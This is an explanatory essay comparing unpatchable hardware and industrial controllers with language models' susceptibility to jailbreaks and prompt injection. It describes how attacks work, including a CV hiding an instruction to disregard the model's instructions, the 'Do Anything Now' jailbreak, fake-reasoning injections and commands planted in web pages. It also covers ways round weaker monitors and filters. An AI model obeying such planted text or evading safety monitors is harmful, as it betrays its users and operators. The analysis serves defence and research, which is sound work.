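# Security practice for components that cannot be patched, applied to language models

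## Unpatchable components and jailbreaks: the background

In computer security, an unpatchable component is hardware or software that stays in use with a known flaw because removing the flaw is impossible or impractical. Old industrial controllers are the usual example. Engineers have long managed such components by putting protections around them, limiting what can reach them, monitoring them, and deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now seem to pose a similar problem. Their developers train them to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings that get around the training.

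### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not want. An exploit is a working method, often a short program, for taking advantage of the flaw. A flaw can go unnoticed for years before anyone writes an exploit for it. Souppaya and Scarfone (2022), in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that an organisation accepts the risk from such flaws by default whenever it uses software. The risk usually rises once a flaw becomes public, because more attackers start writing exploits for it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that attackers can sometimes work out an exploit from a public report or even from the security patch itself.

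A patch, such as a phone's security update, is a change to a component that removes a flaw. Patching is the normal remedy because, as Souppaya and Scarfone explain in their guide, only a patch, an update or an upgrade to a sound version can eliminate a vulnerability completely and keep all the software's functions. A firewall leaves the flaw in place, and insurance only shares the cost of an attack. Switching off the faulty feature removes the danger, but users lose the feature. When the guide was published, US federal agencies had two weeks to deal with any flaw newly added to an official list of those that attackers were already using.

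Installing a patch can interrupt work, and a bad patch can break something or open a new hole, so careful organisations test patches first, which gives attackers more time. Some equipment cannot be patched at all, because the vendor has stopped supporting it, it has no means of taking updates, or it does a job that nobody can interrupt. Souppaya and Scarfone call such equipment "unpatchable assets" and advise owners to plan other long-term protections for it, which engineers call compensating controls.

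### A controller and a language model

Many unpatchable components belong to operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as power plants and factory lines. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic unit, a control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller applies an algorithm to the measurement and a target value, called the set point, and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve, which opens or closes. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others. Engineers program the controller's instructions into its memory.

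Equipment of this kind often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for ordinary office computers, and many older systems lack passwords or encryption. An attacker who reaches such a controller over the network needs only a well-formed command to open a valve. The defender has one advantage, which is that the commands are few and an engineer can write down what each of them does to the plant.

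Nobody can draw up such a list for a language model. It works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes which one is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats until the answer is complete. It learns to do this from patterns in an enormous quantity of text, including encyclopedia articles, news stories and computer programs. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (The Star, 2026) reports that a user can coax a model in this raw state into explaining how to buy illegal firearms online. So before release, developers train the model to refuse certain requests using reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the model, so an engineer can't look it up and correct it as they could a set point.

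A model's prompt, or input, usually has several parts. In a commercial product these are the instructions of the company that built it, the user's message, any documents or web pages the product has fetched, and the model's own earlier output. A person would give these parts very different weight, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens, in which special markers called role tags show who is speaking. The tags only weakly affect which role the model assigns to a passage. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured how strongly each token registered inside a model as belonging to each role. When the experimenters removed every tag from a conversation, the model's internal activity still sorted the text into the right roles. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, passages in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning. Because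 style outweighed the tags, a person who controls the wording of a text has some control over which role the model assigns to it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Attackers exploit this sensitivity to wording in two ways that people often confuse. The two are easiest to tell apart by who attacks and who is harmed.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards should prevent. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes the common form, in which the user wraps a forbidden request in additional text to trick the system into answering. The user is the attacker, and the victims are usually outsiders, such as the owner of a computer that the user then breaks into. Some jailbreaks have no victim. For example, some people enjoy getting a model to recite its system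 prompt, the standing instructions that most products give it. Anthropic does not try to prevent this, and publishes its system prompts anyway.

In prompt injection, a third party who may never touch the system plants text in material the model will read, and the model follows that text against the wishes of its user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a mild example. A recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether CVs meet a job's requirements, and one applicant has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the recruiter gets a worse shortlist. The harm can be greater when the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions through software tools. David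 C warns that, in the worst case, the attacker can do whatever direct access to those tools would allow.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Willison (2024) complained in a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept confusing the two terms. Under Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, prompt injection requires an application that combines its developer's trusted text with untrusted text from elsewhere, whereas jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

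That test usually gives the same answer as asking who is harmed, but not always. For example, a customer might type an instruction into a shop's chatbot to make it promise an absurd discount. This is prompt injection by Willison's definition, although the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak, and the victim is the operator.

This difference affects which defences work. Requiring an agent to ask its user for permission before it sends an email can stop an injection, because the user is the intended victim and wants the attack to fail, but it is useless against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Checking customers' identities and closing abusers' accounts may deter a jailbreaker, but it does little to stop a stranger who has hidden an instruction in a web page.

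### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single forbidden behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is one technique that unlocks a whole class of them. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a passage of text from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any forbidden request, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, to get an answer. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, whose team at the UK AI Security Institute attacks models to test them, judges a technique by whether it keeps working through a harmful project that takes many exchanges. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe and distinguishes it from a single toxic reply posted online.

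Such a reply is also weak evidence of how well a model resists more dangerous requests. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributes the gap to companies having concentrated their effort on a few kinds of misuse.

The breadth of a jailbreak became a political question in June 2026. Amazon researchers had reported a way round the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released days before. The US government responded with export controls on the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from all users for almost three weeks. According to CNAS, the company spoke of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed the credibility of the partner who had reported it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later placed the jailbreaks reported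 so far in a third, milder category. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets some requests within that margin past the filters, but does not reach the behaviour they are meant to stop. Both CNAS and Anthropic proposed breadth as one measure of a jailbreak's severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system that also takes account of scope.

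There is still no agreed definition of a universal jailbreak. CNAS requires it to work on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) requires it to succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one of the fields of misuse under test. By that standard, the testers found numerous universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none in Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. But CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions another that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. These findings can all be true, because the definitions differ, OpenAI may have changed its safeguards between tests, and one team may have searched harder or better than another. Whether testers find any universal jailbreaks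 depends on how they search as well as on the model.

A narrow jailbreak can still be serious. Anthropic rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. AI Frontiers cautions that they remain dangerous in high-risk fields, which seems right when the one behaviour they unlock is the one the attacker needs.

### Who runs the model and who builds on it

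A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or another provider, and customers reach it over a network. Souppaya and Scarfone observe that when a company rents software online, the vendor handles the patching. Similarly, the developer of a hosted model can change it for every customer at once, or withdraw it. The developer can also add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read prompts, outputs or internal activity and block what looks harmful. Anthropic responded to the Amazon report by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming.

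An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set by training, anyone can download and run. Its developer can publish a better version but cannot change or recall the copies already taken. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights the attacker can manipulate, since such an attacker can remove the guardrails. The developer is like a manufacturer whose old controllers are still in use, but is worse off in one respect, because the owner of a controller normally wants it to be secure, whereas the person running a copy of the model may be the attacker.

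Developers and deployers can also apply different protections. The developer of a model is often a different company from the deployer, the business that builds a product on it. The developer decides how to train the model to refuse, and on a hosted service it can look for patterns of misuse across many customers. A deployer such as the recruitment firm in the CV example usually has no say in either, but it chooses which documents reach the model, what actions the model's output can trigger, and what to record. Much of the work against prompt injection therefore falls to the deployer, who knows that the recruiter's instructions deserve trust and that an applicant's file does not. Keeping dangerous knowledge from a determined user is mainly the developer's job.

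In the strict sense, a patch removes a flaw from the component itself. Anthropic's new classifier stopped a particular technique, but it is a separate system placed around the model, so it is not a patch in this sense. Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and David C warns that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Is the model's weakness permanent in the way that a flaw in an old controller is, or have developers just not repaired it yet? If it is permanent, do remedies that engineers devised for machines with a short list of commands work on a component that accepts any text?

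## What makes a flaw permanent in controllers and chips

In practice, a flaw is permanent when nobody can remove it from a component already in use, or when removing it would cost more than the owner will pay. There are four main reasons this happens. Some flaws are in hardware that nobody can rewrite, and some come from the very property that people buy the component for. Others remain because a repair would stop the component from working with the equipment around it. In other cases a repair is possible, but the maker no longer issues fixes or the plant cannot stop to install them. The reason determines who could still remove the flaw, and at what price.

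### Code that nobody can rewrite

In September 2019 a researcher who uses the name axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in the start-up code of every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the 8 and X (2017). When one of these phones starts, its processor first runs this code, which is built into the chip at the factory. The code checks Apple's cryptographic signature on the next piece of software, which checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. Every later check depends on the start-up code, so Apple put it in read-only memory, where neither attackers nor Apple can alter it.

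The mistake is in the code that handles USB connections when the phone is in a recovery mode. If a data transfer breaks off at the wrong moment, the code releases a block of memory but later keeps using it. An attacker at the other end of the cable can put their own data there and take control of the phone before it checks any signatures. Apple fixed the same mistake in 2018 in a later stage of the start-up software, which it can update, and axi0mX said that many researchers must have seen the fix.

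Only Apple could remove the flaw, and only by making new chips. It did so for the iPhones released from autumn 2018 onwards, but owners of older phones had to buy a new one to get rid of the flaw. Security researchers advised people who feared theft or seizure to replace their phones, or at least to choose a long passcode. Most other owners could reasonably ignore the flaw, because an attacker needs the phone in hand and loses control when it restarts, and on all but the oldest of these phones a separate processor protects the keys to the owner's data.

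In 2020, Apple released a partial fix with iOS 14, which changed the software on that separate processor. On the newer of the affected models, the processor would not unlock the owner's data if the phone had started through recovery mode. Researchers soon bypassed this on the iPhone 7 by exploiting a flaw in the separate processor itself. On the iPhone 8 and X, hobbyists who used checkm8 to run unapproved software on their own phones had to switch off the passcode first. The flaw in the start-up code remained, but Apple had reduced what an attacker could gain from it by updating software that could still be changed.

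### A leak that comes with speed

Spectre, which researchers at Google and several universities and companies disclosed in January 2018, is harder to blame on a mistake. Modern processors work much faster than the memory that supplies them. Suppose that before reading an item from a list, a program must check the item's position against the list's length, which has not yet arrived from memory. The processor predicts the result of the check from earlier runs and carries on without waiting, then throws the work away if the prediction was wrong. Engineers call this speculative execution.

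After the processor throws the work away, the data it fetched in the meantime stays in its cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. A Spectre attacker first makes repeated valid requests, so that the processor predicts the next one will be valid too, and then makes an invalid one. The processor briefly reads a secret that the check should have protected, and uses it to choose which location in memory to fetch next. The attacker can't see the secret, but can time how long each location takes to read. The fastest is the one already in the cache, and its position reveals the secret. The program still computes the right answer, which is partly why chip designers overlooked the problem for so long.

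Processors from Intel, AMD and Arm all had the Spectre flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a security body at Carnegie Mellon University, first told owners that only replacing the hardware would fully remove it. Within days it advised installing updates instead, because almost no unaffected hardware was available. The chips in the Raspberry Pi computers of the time were immune because they did not execute instructions speculatively, but they were also far slower than the processors in ordinary computers. Chip makers could remove Spectre completely by giving up speculation, but their processors would lose much of the speed that customers pay for.

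Software makers and chip makers have instead limited speculation where it seems most dangerous, and each limit reduces speed somewhat. In November 2018 Linux developers switched on a defence that stops programs sharing a processor core from influencing each other's predictions. It slowed some tasks by up to half. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, questioned whether the protection was worth the slowdown, and the developers soon restricted it to programs that request it. Browser makers moved each website into a separate process so that a malicious page could reach fewer secrets. In 2022 researchers at ETH Zurich used an attack called Retbleed to show that one of the main software defences from 2018 failed on some Intel and AMD processors. In their tests, the patches for Retbleed slowed processors by 14% to 39%.

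Meltdown, a related flaw that became public on the same day, was easier to eliminate. It also relied on speculation, but it worked only because some processors, mostly Intel's, briefly let a program use protected data before they had finished checking its permission. Intel fixed this in later chips without giving up speculation. A flaw can therefore depend on a valuable property and still be temporary, but Spectre has lasted because the prediction itself leaks information.

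### Repairs that would break compatibility

Many older controllers have no passwords because their designers assumed that anyone with the engineering software and a network path to the controller was authorised. *These Iranian-affiliated Attackers Didn't Need a Zero-Day. They Just Used the Manual*, by Nozomi Networks, a company that sells monitoring for industrial plants, describes this assumption. It was reasonable while plants kept their networks separate from everything else.

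In June 2022 the security firm Forescout published OT:ICEFALL, a catalogue of 56 flaws in devices from ten makers, and described many of the devices as "insecure by design". Some used protocols that could not check who had sent a command, and others accepted new firmware without checking who had written it. Many of the devices nevertheless had security certifications. The industrial security company Claroty explains in *The Importance of Compensating Controls in Cybersecurity* that patches were not readily available because the flaws were inherent in the devices' firmware or protocols.

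A maker could add a password check to such a protocol. But the workstations, display panels and other controllers that send commands would need to supply the password, and some of them may be decades old or come from other companies. Until the owner has replaced or updated them all, the controller must either keep accepting unprotected commands or stop working with part of the plant. The makers in OT:ICEFALL mostly advised owners to divide up their networks, control access and watch for intruders. Claroty, which strongly supports this advice, sells products for all three measures, but an owner with no patch had few other options.

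#### The shared key in Rockwell's controllers

Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers verify the software that connects to them, but the check relies on a secret cryptographic key that an attacker can steal. Engineers program the controllers with Studio 5000 Logix Designer, which, according to Security Affairs, signs its messages with this key so that the controller can check the signature before accepting them. Every copy of the software uses the same key, so anyone who extracts it can write a program that impersonates Rockwell's and connects to any Logix controller they can reach. According to Claroty's *Critical Authentication Bypass in Rockwell Software*, the attacker could then change the controller's settings or the program it runs, disrupting the factory's production.

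Claroty told Rockwell about the flaw in 2019, and Kaspersky and a laboratory at Soonchunhyang University in South Korea found it independently. Rockwell disclosed it on 25 February 2021. The flaw is publicly registered as CVE-2021-22681, and *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists its severity as 10.0, the highest possible score. An attacker can exploit it over a network without a password, special conditions or any action by a user. CISA later scored it 9.8, in an assessment included in GCVE's public database record *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), because it did not count the harm as spreading beyond the flawed component. Both scores are in the "critical" range.

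Rockwell determined that no patch could deal with the flaw. Rockwell Automation's advisory, *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), does not explain why, but the design suggests a reason. If Rockwell changed the key in its software, the controllers already in factories would reject the new version. If it changed the key in the controllers, customers and contractors with older copies of the software could no longer connect. A new shared key could also leak the way the old one did. The list of affected models now includes the ControlLogix 5590, which was not in the 2021 register entry, so Rockwell seems to have kept the scheme in newer hardware.

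For almost every model, Rockwell's first recommendation is to turn a physical switch on the controller to "Run", which blocks remote changes to its program. This causes no inconvenience until an engineer needs to change the program, when somebody has to go to the controller and turn the switch back. Rockwell also advises owners to keep controllers off the internet and behind firewalls, and to check their logs for unexpected changes.

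Rockwell's other main remedy is CIP Security, an extension of the industrial protocol that the controllers use. It has each end of a connection prove its identity with certificates or keys that the plant's owner manages, so having Rockwell's built-in key is no longer enough to connect. The level of support for CIP Security depends on the controller model.

| Controller | What Rockwell offers besides the mode switch |
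|---|---|
| ControlLogix 5590, and 5580 with firmware version 32 or later | CIP Security on the controller itself, or through an added communication module |
| ControlLogix 5580 with version 31 | An update to version 32, or the added module |
| ControlLogix 5570 with version 31 or later | The added module |
| CompactLogix 5370 and 5380 | A separate proxy device placed in front of the controller |
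| Older ControlLogix models, GuardLogix safety controllers and several others | Nothing specific to the model |

Rockwell claims that CIP Security, "when properly deployed", remediates the vulnerability. Later in the same advisory, it says only that CIP Security "mitigates" the flaw, and it marks the flaw as not corrected. The stronger claim seems fair for a ControlLogix 5580 with recent firmware, because the owner can set the controller itself to reject a forged connection. A proxy doesn't change the CompactLogix behind it, so an attacker who bypasses the proxy can still use the stolen key. Owners of the oldest models can't use CIP Security at all unless they replace the controller.

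#### What is known about the attacks

On 5 March 2026 CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Rockwell updated its advisory the same day. Federal agencies had until 26 March to apply Rockwell's mitigations, or to stop using any product that had none. SecurityWeek reported in *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* that the company shared no information about the attacks. Neither Rockwell nor CISA has publicly identified the victims or explained how the attackers used the key. The catalogue entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware as "unknown".

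A month later the FBI, CISA and four other US agencies published *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Since at least March, a group linked to Iran had disrupted controllers at water, energy and local government sites, and some victims had lost money. The attackers rented servers, ran Rockwell's programming software on them, and connected to CompactLogix and Micro850 controllers that were open to the internet. The agencies referred owners to Rockwell's 2021 advisory but did not mention the shared key when they described how the attackers got in.

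Security companies disagree about whether the campaign exploited a vulnerability. Claroty's *Advisory* treats it as an exploitation of CVE-2021-22681, whereas Nozomi Networks argues that the attackers exploited no vulnerability, because they used the engineering software as its designers intended. In *Coordinated "cyberattack" on Minnesota water utilities*, snarang of Tenable agrees with Claroty and describes the flaw's use in the campaign as confirmed.

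The published evidence fits Nozomi's account better. An attacker with a working copy of Rockwell's software doesn't need to extract the key from it. The Micro850 is not on Rockwell's list of affected controllers. When the FBI, CISA and their partners updated their warning in July, they reported that the group had reached Siemens and Schneider Electric controllers in the same way, using those makers' own software, and Rockwell's key would be useless there. The agencies described the targets as misconfigured and the attacks as opportunistic, and said they were not highlighting a new vulnerability. None of this explains the catalogue entry in March. The entry may concern another attack that nobody has described publicly, or CISA may count an intruder's use of the genuine software as exploitation of the flaw.

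If Nozomi is right, patching the shared key would not have stopped the campaign, since the intruders were using software that the controllers were designed to trust. Either the mode switch or disconnecting the controllers from the internet would have blocked their changes. Rockwell urged its customers to disconnect in 2024 and again on 20 March 2026. SecurityWeek still counted nearly 6,000 exposed Rockwell devices that month, though it was unclear how many had the flaw. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026) cites a count of 5,219 in April, many of them on mobile phone networks. Nozomi explains that operators need remote access to sites such as pumping stations, which staff cannot easily reach in the middle of the night.

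The consequences became more serious over the year. At one American site, the attackers loaded a program that left the normal process running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a process could become dangerous without its operators noticing. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November, attributes a campaign against exposed controllers in the US and Britain to CyberAv3ngers, a group previously known mainly for defacing operators' screens.

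Investigators know less about a separate wave of attacks in late July, which disrupted water and wastewater services in more than 30 Minnesota communities. According to Tenable's post, nobody has confirmed that the attackers got in through the Rockwell flaw. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026 alone* reports that attacks that month led to boil-water notices and that it was still unclear who was responsible.

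### Fixes that never reach the component

A flaw can be permanent for some owners of a product even when the vendor has a patch for it. Microsoft stopped providing free security updates for Windows XP in April 2014, when many hospitals and factories still depended on it. It kept writing patches for customers who paid for special support, and the British government paid about £5.5 million for a year of support for XP and some other old products. In May 2017, as the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world, Microsoft gave everyone a patch that until then had been available only to those paying customers.

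In other cases the maker has issued a patch, but the plant can't install it right away. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, explain that downtime and testing cost so much in industrial systems that prompt patching is rarely feasible. The owner could shut the plant down to remove the flaw, but often waits for the next planned shutdown. The flaw lasts only until then, though the wait may be long at a plant that runs around the clock. The FBI, CISA and their partners advise owners to install patches during planned shutdowns, but to consider acting sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

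An owner who cannot patch yet needs another safeguard in the meantime, and makers seldom provide one. Huff and colleagues had eight analysts review all of the nearly 1,400 entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities up to mid-2025. Makers had issued no advisory for 11.3% of them. Another 70.4% had advisories that offered no alternative to patching, and 5% had alternatives too general to act on. Only 13.4% came with specific measures a plant could use in place of a patch. Rockwell's model-by-model instructions are unusually good by comparison.

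These figures cover the whole catalogue, most of which concerns ordinary software. The analysts classed only two entries as industrial control software. They estimated that 65.4% of the entries involve software that could plausibly be found in a plant, because engineers' workstations run Windows and web browsers. That estimate is rough because it depends on a language model's sorting of product names. The analysts also tried to fill the gap by working out their own alternatives from public descriptions of the attacks. They produced 252 measures for 198 vulnerabilities, most often dividing the network so that an attacker could not reach the flawed machine. They rated how well they expected these measures to work, but have not yet tested them on real equipment.

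### Hard cases

The checkm8 flaw is permanent for the owner of an iPhone X, because no update will change the chip in that phone. Among Apple's customers as a whole, it has become less common since 2018 as people replace their phones with newer ones that lack it. It makes sense to judge permanence by the unit in service, since that is what its owner has to protect, and to treat replacement as a way of removing the component. Flaws of this kind disappear much more slowly from long-lived factory equipment.

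New hardware does not always remove a flaw. A mistake in read-only code usually disappears with the next chip, because the maker wants to correct it and loses nothing by doing so. But when a flaw comes from a valued property or from the need to work with older equipment, the maker has a reason to build it in again. Chip makers still sell processors that use speculative execution, and Rockwell still lists its newest controllers as affected.

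A program that avoids risky speculation may be safe from the known Spectre attacks, but the processor still leaks, and the next program may be unprotected. This software workaround is best classed as a compensating control, and it slows the program down. Some defences also include updates to the processor's own internal instructions. These updates are a partial patch, since they change the component to block particular ways of exploiting its predictions but leave the prediction in place.

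The loss of speed also shows a weakness in any definition of "unpatchable" that depends on what an owner will accept. A bank that handles other people's secrets might accept a processor at half speed, while a laboratory running its own simulations would not, so the same chip would be patchable for one and unpatchable for the other. This makes it hard to list unpatchable products. It also gives careless owners an excuse, because "we cannot patch this" may only mean that nobody wanted to pay for a weekend's shutdown. An owner who makes the claim should be able to state how much speed, money or downtime a patch would take, and show that the alternative protections are worth having.

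A controller that accepts commands from anyone has a flaw from its owner's point of view, even if its manual describes exactly that behavior, because strangers could open the valves. An owner who works through a list of numbered vulnerabilities could miss this flaw. IOActive warns against waiting for a patch in such cases, because the maker has no defect to repair.

Finally, the protections available against a flaw can change while the component stays in place. When Rockwell disclosed the shared key in February 2021, it had no CIP Security option for its CompactLogix controllers. The proxy device came out that May, but owners who had read only the first version of the advisory would not have known about it.

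## Whether susceptibility to jailbreaks is a permanent flaw

Attackers can jailbreak today's language models, but that alone does not mean the weakness is permanent. People who think it is permanent usually argue that models have no built-in boundary between text they should obey and text they should only read, and that no later training or filter can fully make up for this. They also cite tests in which determined attackers got through almost every defence. Both the missing boundary and the test results are well supported. The claim that nothing could ever fully make up for the missing boundary is weaker, because the theorems cited for it prove something narrower.

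### Instructions and data

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection, the database attack after which Willison named prompt injection. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. If the programmer builds the database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a surname can change what the database does. With a parameterised query, the programmer sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value, never as a command. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare on websites after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults.

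SQL injection can be cured because a database handles commands and values differently, whereas a language model handles all text in the same way. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator's instructions, mark which passages are data, or scan for suspicious text, but David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can always reword them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one. David C concludes only that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy.

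Models may still have learned this distinction, since they learn many things nobody built into them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, tests that possibility. A model might resist a planted command because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or because the command resembles attacks it saw in training. Only recognising the source would protect it against a new kind of attack.

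The experimenters had a language model write fake passages of reasoning in the style of the model under attack, and added them to 313 harmful requests. They tried this on six OpenAI models, which had complied with at most 4% of the requests when these were sent alone or with standard jailbreaks. With the fake reasoning added, the three GPT-5 models complied with between 17% and 52%, and the other three with more than 80%. The quality of the argument made little difference, as absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%.

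The team then had each passage reworded to keep its argument but remove the target model's typical phrasing. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If the passages had worked because of their argument, a change of style should have made little difference. The models seem to have treated the passages as their own reasoning because of the phrasing.

Agents showed the same weakness. The experimenters placed ordinary user messages inside tags that mark the output of a tool, such as a fetched web page. In the four models they examined, the internal signal that the user is speaking stayed between 76% and 88%. They also tried 1,000 times to get an agent to leak a file by planting a command in a web page. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly as the user's and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly.

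These results are good evidence that current training has not taught models to keep track of who is speaking, but they don't show that no training could. The internal measurements come from only four models of modest size, and the experimenters list designing models with clean boundaries as an open problem.

The argument also fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. A user is entitled to give a model instructions, so a model that always knew who was speaking would still have to decide which of the user's requests to refuse. It would no longer mistake a user's message for its own reasoning, but it could still believe a user's convincing lie about why they need something. Similarly, parameterised queries don't stop a clerk who is allowed to search a database from selling the records they find.

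### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no filter could be good enough to replace a missing boundary. Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which established that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. The paper concludes that whatever policy an organisation adopts, some harmful prompts will evade it.

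The proof starts with the set of prompts that a policy blocks. This set is infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt gives a longer one that the policy should also block. For any large number *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

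Suppose a checker, a procedure that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof, could accept one of these statements. Someone could then write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a proof for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The only part of this program that grows with *n* is *n* itself, which takes about log₂ *n* bits to write, or 20 bits if *n* is a million. If the rest takes 10,000 bits, a program of 10,020 bits prints a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never accept any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true.

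This is a standard, valid argument in the theory of computation, but the conclusion Vassilev draws from it is flawed. The statement the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that prints the prompt, which is unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful. The policy also already blocks every prompt in the proof, and the search program needs a way to list those prompts to run.

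If a bank's chatbot accepts only 20 approved questions and blocks every other message, no harmful prompt gets through. The theorem still applies to the chatbot because its set of blocked prompts is infinite, so there are facts about the lengths of programs that no checker can verify. Both points also hold for a filter that blocks everything.

Vassilev would need two further premises to conclude that a harmful prompt gets through: that the filter has to let harmless prompts pass, which any useful product requires, and that no filter its owner could practically run can tell all the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The proof doesn't establish the second premise, though Vassilev gives an informal reason to believe it, which is that language is ambiguous. For example, a question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief.

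Real models accept prompts of limited length, and Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for them. In one branch of that proof, the statement about program length is false, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because no checker can verify a false statement. But the theorem was supposed to supply a true statement that the checker cannot verify. Prompts of limited length also form a finite set, which someone with unlimited time could sort into harmful and harmless ones. The obstacle for real systems is therefore the amount of testing required, and Vassilev is right that current models accept such long inputs that no organisation could test them all.

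*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that must let through prompts from an innocent source and run much faster than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues reason that without the speed requirement, the owner could use the filter's technology in place of the model. They prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no such filter can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones.

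The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computing to open. The puzzle hides a harmful request, and its digits determine the choice of words in a prompt that reads like a harmless one. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the faster filter doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. A companion theorem shows that a filter on the model's answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is itself hard to recognise.

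Both theorems concern models that Ball and colleagues constructed for the proof. They admit that the behaviour is contrived, but say that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. Their example is the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot behaves like the model in the proof. A milder form of the problem does exist in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that an attacker might converse with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

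The theorems also apply only to filters without access to the model's internals. They do not rule out training the model itself to refuse or using a classifier that reads its internal activity. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment about harm has to be part of the model.

A theorem about computer programs shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness most clearly. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides whether each may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. The gatekeeper can catch a violation by running the program, but no finite run without a violation proves that one will never happen.

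For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not settled. Pérez-Acle proves that any gatekeeper that requires checkable evidence will either fail to approve some safe program or approve an unsafe one. A time limit on the programs makes their safety decidable, but in the worst case the check takes about as long as running the program to the limit.

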